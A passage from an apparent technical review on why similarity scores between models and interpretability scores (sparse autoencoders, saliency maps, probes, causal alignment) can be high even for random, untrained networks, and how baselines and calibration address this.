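With a threshold of 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20, and a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0. A perfect score of 1 doesn't change.

If a study reports the best pair of layers, the calibration has to include the search for that pair. The analyst applies each shuffle to all layers of one model at once, repeats the search, and records the highest score. These maxima determine the threshold. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best doesn't work, because in the noise simulations the result still rose with model depth.

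### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that AI models converge on a common representation of the world as they grow larger and more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. To test it, researchers give pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then measure whether the two models treat the same items as similar.

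Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia and 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. The number of units per input ranged from 0.19 to 8, so chance could inflate scores much more for some models than for others. They then correlated each similarity score with the language models' capability. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA but left it near 0.85 for neighbour overlap.

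Convergence in the global layout thus largely disappears, but models still agree on local neighbourhoods, and this agreement increases with capability. They agree on which items are close to each other but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is consistent with the original evidence. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), Huh and colleagues reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA.

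The agreement between vision and language models appears to be very local. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) connected each model's items with the shortest tree of links and looked for links shared by a vision model and a language model. About 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

Later work also found that the trend depends on the test material. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) expanded the Wikipedia set from 1,024 pairs to a million, the relation between neighbour overlap and language performance weakened. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models with captions of different quality. The models' scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge had a correlation of 0.46 with neighbour overlap for short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66, both before and after calibration, for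 detailed descriptions written by people. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning did not correlate significantly with overlap, so the trend may apply mainly to abilities that depend on knowledge of the world.

### Why shuffling can't show that similarity was learned

Shuffling breaks every relation between two models, including the one that comes from their inputs. Suppose two untrained networks with the same architecture but different seeds process the same photographs. Both preserve much of the similarity between the photographs, so their activations agree. For the infinitely wide random layers that Cho and Saul analysed, the two networks' tables of similarities between photographs would be identical, and CKA would be 1. Shuffling the photographs in one network would destroy this agreement, so the calibrated score would correctly indicate a strong relationship even though neither network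 has learned anything.

Gröger and colleagues define their null as the absence of any relationship, so a calibrated score above zero means that two models are related. The score doesn't identify the cause, but that isn't an error in their method.

The problem should be smaller when one model receives pictures and the other captions, because pixels and words share little surface structure. They may still share some, for example if crowded scenes tend to have longer captions. Two vision models given identical pictures have much more in common before training. Herbst and colleagues found overlaps above 0.3 between separately trained vision and language models on two collections of captioned photographs, and about 0.5 between models of the same kind. The larger number isn't necessarily better evidence of learning, since more of it could come from the inputs. Herbst and colleagues knew of no earlier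 study that had compared these cross-modal scores with those of randomly initialised models.

### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

A direct way to deal with shared inputs is to remove their similarity from the comparison. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compute a table *K*⁰ of similarities between the raw inputs, such as the pixels of each pair of images. For each network's own table *K*, they then use regression to find the multiple of *K*⁰ that fits it best, and subtract it:

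$$K_{\text{adjusted}} = K - \hat{\alpha} K^0$$

The method applies CKA or RSA to the two adjusted similarity tables. For CKA, it also removes the negative eigenvalues that the subtraction can create, because CKA requires tables without them.

Cui and colleagues tested this on the first layer of ResNet-18, an image network. They made two random networks by adding different noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to every weight of a trained network. CKA was 0.99 between the two random networks, but only 0.95 between the trained network and a version trained further on CIFAR-10. After the adjustment, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, the order one would expect. This demonstration used only 20 images, so chance inflation may have raised all four scores.

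A larger test used the similarity between random networks as the baseline. Cui and colleagues created 50 random ResNets, by shuffling trained weights in one version and adding heavy noise in another, and measured how similar they were to each other. They then trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared each with a network trained on ImageNet. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, none of these trained pairs scored significantly higher on ordinary CKA than the noisy random networks, and 28% scored significantly higher than the shuffled ones. On adjusted CKA, all of them scored significantly higher than both. But from the fifth block onwards, adjusted CKA distinguished at most 4% of the trained pairs from random networks, and none in the last two blocks.

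Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper features really differ, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes. They also acknowledge that input similarity may not be an additive part of a deep layer's table. If it isn't, subtracting a multiple of it leaves some of its influence behind.

The adjustment can also help with text. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, expecting it to change more for languages that differ more from English. The rank correlation between language similarity and model similarity was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the adjusted version.

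An untrained baseline is still needed after subtracting input similarity, because the adjusted score still includes structure that comes from the architecture, such as the tolerance to small shifts that pooling adds. This structure could explain part of the random pair's remaining 0.43. The subtraction can also remove structure that both networks learned, if that structure correlates with pixel similarity.

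### Three comparisons

Studies that use untrained networks as a control can pair them in different ways, and each pairing answers a different question:

| Pair | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| A trained and an untrained network | How closely the trained representation resembles one that random weights produce |
| Two untrained networks | How much similarity architecture and inputs produce without learning |
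| Two trained networks | How similar the finished models are, whatever the cause |

To test whether the similarity between two trained models comes from training, researchers compare their score with that of two untrained networks. The untrained networks must have the same two architectures and be scored with the same analysis. Scoring a trained network against an untrained one doesn't provide this baseline.

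Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, compared three image networks with untrained copies of themselves. The networks were ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, and he used the second-to-last layer of each. He also compared the trained networks with each other:

| Measure | Shuffled images | Trained and untrained, same architecture | Two trained architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
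| Debiased CKA | below 0.001 | 0.010–0.058 | 0.36–0.54 |
| RSA | −0.006 to −0.003 | 0.015–0.181 | 0.33–0.52 |
| Bures similarity | 0.264–0.294 | 0.129–0.383 | 0.478–0.595 |

A trained network is far more similar to a trained network of another architecture than to an untrained copy of itself, as measured by debiased CKA. By this measure, training changed this layer almost completely.

Bures similarity gives a less clear result. It measures how closely two networks' activations match after the best possible rotation, and fitting that rotation produces some agreement even in shuffled data. The untrained GoogLeNet scored 0.383 against its trained version, not far below the 0.478 between trained ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet. The untrained ResNet-152 scored only 0.129, less than the shuffled data did, so the score expected by chance isn't the same for every pair. It depends on the number of images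 and on how each network's activity is distributed over directions. Armenta used 2,048 images for the controls and 25,000 for the trained pairs, and he draws no conclusion about architectures from the Bures scores.

These results don't show that the similarity of 0.36 to 0.54 between trained networks of different architectures is learned. An untrained ResNet and an untrained DenseNet might also resemble each other, but Armenta did not test such pairs.

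### How similar untrained networks are to each other

Similarity scores can be much higher between two untrained networks than between a trained and an untrained one. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) reports that neighbour overlap between untrained networks with the same architecture but different seeds averaged 0.83 (range 0.72 to 0.89). Overlap was lower between untrained networks from different model families, and close to zero between pretrained and untrained networks. A researcher who used only the trained–untrained score as a baseline would conclude that almost any similarity between trained models was learned. Mahner and colleagues found a related pattern in vision models, where untrained networks share dimensions with each other that differ strongly from the learned ones.

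Three studies give scores for both untrained and trained pairs:

| Networks | Measure | Untrained pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, first layer | CKA | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 14 language models, average over pairs | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| 14 language models, average over pairs | Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, middle layers | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, middle layers | Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

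The ResNet scores come from Cui and colleagues, before their adjustment. The untrained pair scores higher than the trained pair in every CKA comparison.

The results for 14 language models come from *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) and are based on activity at the last token of each of 800 reasoning problems. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the apparent convergence between language models comes from architecture. However, they used ordinary CKA, and the models have more units per layer than there were problems, so chance inflation could account for part of the 0.864 score. If random networks vary in more directions than trained ones, this inflation would also raise their score more.

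The neighbour overlap between the untrained models was 0.592, far above the chance level of about 0.006 for five neighbours and 800 problems. The problems came from four benchmarks with different formats and typical lengths, so problems from the same benchmark may be neighbours even in random networks. If so, a more uniform set of problems would lower the untrained baseline.

Usama and Chang also found that trained models were more similar on problems most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830). This is hard to explain if models become similar by representing reality correctly. Mathematics was an exception, with greater similarity on the easier problems.

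*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, two language models with different architectures, before and after training. Training made them much less alike according to CKA but more alike according to neighbour overlap. The study also tested whether the untrained models represented related items as more similar than unrelated ones. None of the 20 tests was significant, so a CKA above 0.8 does not imply that two models share any meaningful categories. The study could compute all the baselines only for this pair of models.

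### When CKA misses shared structure

CKA can be so low for trained models partly because it gives most of the weight to the strongest directions of activity. Suppose two networks share 99 directions, each with a variance of 1, and each network also has one direction with a variance of 100 that is unrelated to anything in the other. Even with unlimited inputs, CKA would be only 99/(99 + 100²), or about 0.01. The shared directions still make up about half of each network's total variance, so the networks could agree on many neighbours. A few dominant directions could produce the pattern in Qwen2 and FLAN-T5.

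CKA can also fall when a network's function hasn't changed. Armenta multiplied each unit by a random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusted the rest of the network to compensate, which leaves its outputs the same. Debiased CKA between the original and rescaled networks was 0.90 to 0.94 instead of 1. A CKA of 1 also doesn't guarantee that two models will behave alike in further training. Sweeney (2026) proves in *The Geometry of Updates* that two tasks can have identical activations and still require completely unrelated changes to the output layer.

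Two trained networks that score below the untrained baseline may still have learned something in common, because training can replace the input structure that random networks share with new features that overlap only in part, or only in low-variance directions. But since untrained networks score even higher, the trained pair's CKA, however high, is not by itself evidence of learned convergence.

Some untrained networks have very little in common. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained models aligned 30 to 100 times more strongly than their randomly initialised counterparts on both of its metrics. Because CKA can't exceed 1, a ratio of 30 means the random networks scored at most 0.033. Published CKA values for untrained networks range from nearly 0 to 0.99, depending on the architecture, layer, inputs and version of the score, so no single number can serve as the untrained baseline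 for all models.

Similarity before training may predict similarity afterwards. *To Align or Not To Align* reports that the neighbour overlap between untrained networks correlated with the overlap between their pretrained versions, at 0.69 across 21 pairs of vision-model families and 0.91 across 42 pairs of text-model families. This may be because architecture influences what networks represent throughout training. But models with similar architectures may also have similar training data and objectives, which could produce the same correlation. Training different architectures on the same data, and the same architecture on different data, would help separate these explanations.

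## Interpretability methods tested on random networks

Interpretability methods produce labels, pictures or diagrams of what happens inside a model, usually with a score for how good these are. Like a brain score, an interpretability score can be high for a network with random weights. The sparse autoencoder is the method most thoroughly tested on such networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

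A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more features than it has units, giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Each activation vector is then a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to recover the full set and identify which directions are active at any moment.

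An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list *z* made up mostly of zeros, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *f* is ReLU or a similar function that sets many entries to zero. Each entry of *z* is called a latent, and the matching column of *W*_dec is its direction. The standard form of training minimises

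$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the summed size of the latents multiplied by a constant λ, so training favours solutions with few active latents. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*.

### Scoring the explanations

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many for people to label, so researchers use a language model. They run a large amount of text through the network under study and collect the passages where a given latent is most active. A language model reads these passages and writes a short explanation, such as "terms for units of measurement". A language model then uses only this explanation to predict where the latent is active in other passages. The accuracy of its predictions is the auto-interpretability score.

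The prediction task comes in several versions. In simulation, the language model estimates the latent's activity on every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activity. This takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use detection or fuzzing instead. In detection, the language model only identifies which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens marked with special characters, and the language model identifies the passages where the marked tokens are the ones that activated the latent.

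Studies often report results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A latent can score well on these tests without reflecting anything the model learned. For example, one sentence can perfectly explain a latent that is active on every occurrence of "papers" and nowhere else.

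### Trained and random language models compared

Heap and colleagues tested whether SAE scores can distinguish a trained language model from a random one. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, using up to five versions of each: the trained model, its original starting weights, two re-randomised copies (one kept the trained embeddings), and the trained model with random noise in place of its token vectors.

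Heap and colleagues trained a separate SAE for every layer of the smaller models and for every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE had 64 latents for every dimension of the model's activity, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text. For each SAE, they picked 100 latents at random, had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 write the explanations, and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

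In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with noise as input scored close to chance. The pattern was similar for the detection scores. Standard reconstruction measures, such as the share of variance the SAE explains, were also broadly similar for trained and random models and often much lower for the noise version.

The noise version has trained layers but no consistent vector for each word, and the random versions have the reverse, so the score depends much more on consistent vectors than on trained layers.

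The re-randomised copies were closer to the trained model than the original starting weights were, especially in the total activity of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because re-randomising preserves the scale of the trained weights.

The main results also held with SAEs of other sizes and with ten times as much training text. For the model with a billion weights, Heap and colleagues also trained a deliberately poor SAE, with only two latents per dimension and four latents active at a time. It reconstructed the activity clearly worse than the standard SAE, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar. A high auto-interpretability score is therefore weak evidence even that the SAE describes the activity well.

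Despite the overlap, the trained model could have a modest advantage that the comparison missed. If individual latents' scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the difference between two averages of 100 latents would have a standard error of about 0.03. Only the smallest model was run with more than one seed. But users of the method would normally expect a large gap between a working language model and a random one, and a gap that large would have been visible.

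### Why loss recovered cannot serve as a comparison

One common SAE metric seems to separate trained from random models, but it has no useful meaning for random ones. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activity. The reference point is the loss (prediction error) when zeros replace the activity:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

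Suppose a trained model has a loss of 2.5 with its original activity, 10 when zeros replace that activity, and 3.25 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces it. Zeros raise the loss by 7.5 and the reconstruction raises it by 0.75, so the SAE recovers 1 − 0.75/7.5, or 90%, of the loss added by zeros. The main SAE of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% by this measure.

A random model predicts text very badly whatever its activity. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, giving every token the same probability produces a loss of about 10.8. Suppose a random model has a loss of 10.90 with its original activity and 10.85 when that activity is replaced with zeros. A reconstruction with a loss of 10.85 would then recover 0%, one with 10.90 would recover 100%, and one with 10.95 would recover 200%. Tiny fluctuations determine the result because the model has no predictive ability for the SAE to preserve.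 Heap and colleagues therefore treat the metric as meaningful only for the trained model.

### What did separate trained from random models

The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The clearest difference was in the kinds of latents the SAEs found.

Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate a latent. They took the passages where it was most active, computed the share *p*ₜ of its total activity that fell on each token *t*, and calculated the entropy:

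$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that is active only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is divided equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if deeper layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth. High entropy alone doesn't indicate abstraction, because the noise version had high entropy throughout. Its latents responded to many tokens in no pattern that an explanation could capture.

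Combining entropy with the auto-interpretability score distinguished all three cases. In random models, explanations worked less well for latents that responded to more tokens. The trained model had some latents with both high entropy and a high score, meaning that one explanation could describe their responses to many different tokens, but averaging over all latents obscures this group.

The sample latents that Heap and colleagues published illustrate the difference. One from layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to the word "trainers" whether it means tennis coaches, medical training devices or running shoes. One from layer 8 of the trained model responds to "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies.

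### Structure in the text and structure in the model

One would expect a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a random transformer to learn single-word latents, because the transformer's deeper layers still carry the input tokens. An SAE at layer 12 can therefore learn a latent specific to the word "trainers".

Heap and colleagues describe the more general version of this argument. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, *x* = *Dz*, then multiplying it by any weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions change from *D* to *WD*, but the same few entries of *z* are active. A random linear layer thus keeps the sparse structure of its input. In toy experiments, small random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random transformers.

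On this account, an SAE trained on a random network may describe its activity correctly, because the text contains words that are individually rare, the network passes this structure on, and the SAE picks it up. The mistake would be to conclude that the model had learned the features. Heap and colleagues accept that this may be happening and don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

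The scoring procedure also contributes to the similarity, because single-word latents are the easiest to explain and random models have more of them. Harder test passages wouldn't necessarily help. Bricken and colleagues, for example, included the latent's strongest tokens in unfamiliar contexts in their test. A latent that responds to a word in every context passes such a test, but a learned latent that depends on context may fail it if the explanation is imprecise.

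In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a random control on a language model with one layer and 512 units. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Heap and colleagues cite this as a case where auto-interpretability scores discriminated well between trained and random models, but Bricken and colleagues report in their appendix that the random model's features had the higher median score. Some of these features responded to a single token and scored very well, while the rest scored about as badly as ordinary units.

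Other comparisons in the same study did favour the trained model:

- Among features that responded to more than one token, those of the trained model scored higher.
- A human rater, who did not know which items were features and which were ordinary units in the main comparison, gave the trained model's features higher ratings. Part of this advantage was built in, because the ratings gave credit for sensible effects on the model's output and a shuffled model has none.
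- A language model used each explanation to judge which next tokens the feature would make more likely. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, the same as guessing, for the random one.

The third comparison is the most informative because the SAE gets no information about the later part of the model. If a feature responds to Arabic text and also makes Arabic characters more likely to come next, the model must have connected the two during training. Regularities in the text can explain why the feature responds to Arabic, but not why it affects the output this way.

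Games offer another way to separate the effects of the data from those of the model. According to Heap and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure from chess games considerably better with trained transformers than with random ones. In ordinary text, a rare word often corresponds to a concept, so a network that preserves words also preserves many concepts. In chess, a concept such as a knight fork depends on where several pieces stand, and no single move in the game record identifies it, so SAEs can extract less from a random network that merely preserves the moves.

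### Randomising the tool instead of the model

Researchers use a random model to test whether the model's training affects the score. They can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the SAE, to test whether the SAE's own training matters. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using the language models Gemma-2-2B, from Google, and Llama-3-8B, from Meta.

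Three versions of the SAE limit what training can change. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions are random and fixed, while the encoder still learns when to activate each latent. In the frozen-encoder version, fixed random projections determine which inputs activate each latent, and training sets only the activation threshold and the decoder. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions start out random and can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

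Besides measuring reconstruction and auto-interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues tested how useful the latents are in two ways. Sparse probing takes the single latent whose activity differs most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well it classifies new texts. Causal editing tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others. The researchers process "Paris", replace some of its latents with those for "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

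In the headline comparison, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, these are the best results for each test, and they come from different SAEs. The full results for one type of SAE in the middle of Gemma are less even:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
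|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted SAE matches the trained one in every column. Guessing gives 0.50 on sparse probing, so the frozen encoder's 0.64 beats guessing by about 62% as much as the trained SAE does. Across all models and layers, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training the SAE usually helps, but by much less than one would expect if these tests depended on finding the model's real features.

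Another weakness of the causal editing score is that it can't distinguish good SAEs from bad ones in a later layer of Gemma. Every SAE there, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.52, which is no clear improvement on an edit that changes nothing. Such an edit would score about 0.5, because it fails completely at changing the intended fact but preserves all the others.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. It can therefore combine 0.8 of the starting vector with 0.6 of a real feature at right angles to it, which gives it a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has almost no chance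 of starting close enough to a given feature to reach it, but a latent can be useful without matching a feature exactly. A stricter limit of 0.95, which restricts the learned part to 0.31, lowered the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and barely changed sparse probing.

The frozen encoder is a stricter control for sparse probing and auto-interpretability, because both depend on when a latent is active. About 30% of its latents still had interpretability scores above 0.7. Gemma had learned to represent related texts similarly, and a random projection of its activity preserves some of that similarity. Among 73,728 latents, a few will also match a given property by chance, much as a few units in a wide random image network respond to faces.

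Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with known features, to test whether an SAE that reconstructs data well has found its features. Each vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. When all features were equally common, three of four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of these SAEs matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as is typical of real text, the TopK SAE found 43% and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common features.

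The result depends on the number of features per dimension. In a toy test by Heap and colleagues, with 512 features in 256 dimensions, SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly at the right sparsity setting. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so neither case shows directly how well SAEs work on one. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

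### Saliency maps

Testing interpretability methods on random networks is older than SAEs. A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed that such a map should change when the network's weights change. Their simplest example is *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its gradient, the sensitivity of the output to each input, is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so a gradient-based explanation must change with the weights.

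Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps from a trained network with maps from copies whose weights had been randomised, either cumulatively, layer by layer, or one layer at a time with the others left intact. A related test compares the trained network with one trained on randomly shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the network's weights or training data.

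Some saliency methods still produced convincing maps when the network's weights were randomised. Most people would accept a map that outlines a bird as evidence that the network has recognised the bird, but an edge detector can draw the same outline without any network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradients as it passes them back through the network.

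The outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. A good map should highlight that object and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for trained networks clearly differed from those for a random one. In a picture with only one object, the edges and the relevant pixels are nearly the same, so a map can look right whether it traces edges or finds the relevant pixels. A method may therefore fail a randomisation test because it ignores the network, or because the test images leave little room for its maps to differ.

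### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activity. High accuracy could mean that the network represents the property, or that the probe learned it from the labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn as well as on the network's representations.

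Their control leaves the network alone and randomises the labels. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, the researcher gives each distinct word a random part of speech and then uses that label wherever the word occurs. "Walk" might become an adverb throughout the data. A second probe trains on these labels, and the difference between the two accuracies is the selectivity:

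$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part-of-speech labels were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one can't tell whether a probe with low selectivity relied on spurious features.

Random labels are an imperfect control because the network may still contain information that helps predict them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached about 94% on the real labels and 74% on the random ones. That would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although other tests in the same study suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the random labels depend on which word is present, and the network represents that, so some of the 74% is due to the network and not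 the probe.

Control tasks remain in use and can target specific confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a model's internal state from one point in its written reasoning would lead to a successful answer. States from earlier points succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

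A probing study that uses a control task still needs an untrained network as a baseline. Suppose a probe predicts the length of a sentence from the activity of an untrained GPT-2. If the control task gives each sentence a random label, the labels of new sentences can't be predicted, so the probe would look highly selective for length. Yet a probe of the trained network might be no more accurate. The control task would correctly show that the activity contains information about length, but comparison with the untrained network would be needed to show that the information didn't come from training.

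Both concerns matter in research on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the model had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and was not given the rules. Its only task was to predict legal moves. Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activity.

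In Othello, the sequence of moves completely determines the board. A random network that preserves the moves therefore contains all the information needed to work out the board, and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and do this itself. So the claim that Othello-GPT learned a model of the board needs a random-network baseline. Li and colleagues found that non-linear probes worked better than linear ones, which makes the baseline more important because a non-linear probe can do more of the computation. They also changed the model's internal board state and found that this controlled its moves in certain situations.

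Later work made it less plausible that the probe had learned the game from labelled examples. Bricken and colleagues recount that Nanda and colleagues found another way to describe the board, which linear directions in the network's activity could represent. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in linking their activity to the board with an unsupervised method.

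### Causal alignment

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Causal methods are meant to avoid this by changing the network's activity and checking whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis is a simple algorithm whose steps are supposed to correspond to parts of the network.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". One algorithm for this task has a single internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name.

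To test the algorithm, a researcher chooses a base sentence and a source sentence in which the variable has, for example, the opposite value. Replacing the base sentence's value with the source's should change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi". The corresponding swap in the network is called an interchange intervention. An alignment map φ, which must be reversible, first converts the hidden activity *h* into new coordinates. A fixed set *S* of these coordinates stands for the variable. The researcher takes those coordinates from the source sentence and the rest from the base sentence, then converts back:

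$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_S,\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

The network finishes its computation from *h*_new. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of held-out cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

The researcher trains φ to make these answers match, so IIA depends on how flexible φ is. If φ is the identity map, the variable must correspond to particular units, while a linear φ allows it to correspond to any set of directions. Sutter and colleagues also tested non-linear maps, built from reversible neural networks.

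They prove that, under certain assumptions and with no limit on φ, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, and that for any given output, each layer has some activity that can produce it. The network must also have enough units for the algorithm's variables, and the set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text.

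In this argument, φ works much like a lookup table. Because the activity identifies the input, φ can determine what value the algorithm's variable would have and write it into the chosen coordinates. After the swap, the reverse map can take each combination of coordinates to some activity that produces the required answer. The network need not have used the variable. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

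The experiments go further than the theorem because they include random networks that can't solve the task. One task is to judge, given four vectors, whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". With the most flexible map, a small random network reached an IIA above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. In trained networks, the variables seemed easy to find with linear maps in early layers and hard to find in the third. Non-linear maps recovered them almost perfectly in every layer, so a conclusion about where the network stores a variable may depend on the choice of map.

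Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights on the sentences with two names. Only the two largest sizes learned the task, but the random versions of all sizes reached an IIA of about 100% with a non-linear map. The trained versions of the two smallest models scored lower than their random versions, possibly because their activity concentrates in a few directions late in training, which makes the input harder to recover.

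The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map gave a nearly perfect IIA before, during and after that point, so its score could not show whether the model had the ability. Simpler non-linear maps reached a perfect score only later in training. The linear map's score rose roughly with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only at the end. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that it too had learned part of the task.

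Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map can miss information that the network stores non-linearly, while a flexible one can match the network to an algorithm it doesn't implement. They offer no general rule for choosing between the two kinds of map.

### What the failures have in common

All these methods can succeed on a random network because it preserves information about its input. Sutter and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, a transformer with random weights almost always satisfies the assumption that different inputs produce different activity. The rest of a good score can come from outside the network. With a probe or an alignment map, it comes from the part that is fitted. With auto-interpretability, it comes from a language model recognising words that recur in the text. A saliency method may fit nothing and simply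 trace the edges in the picture.

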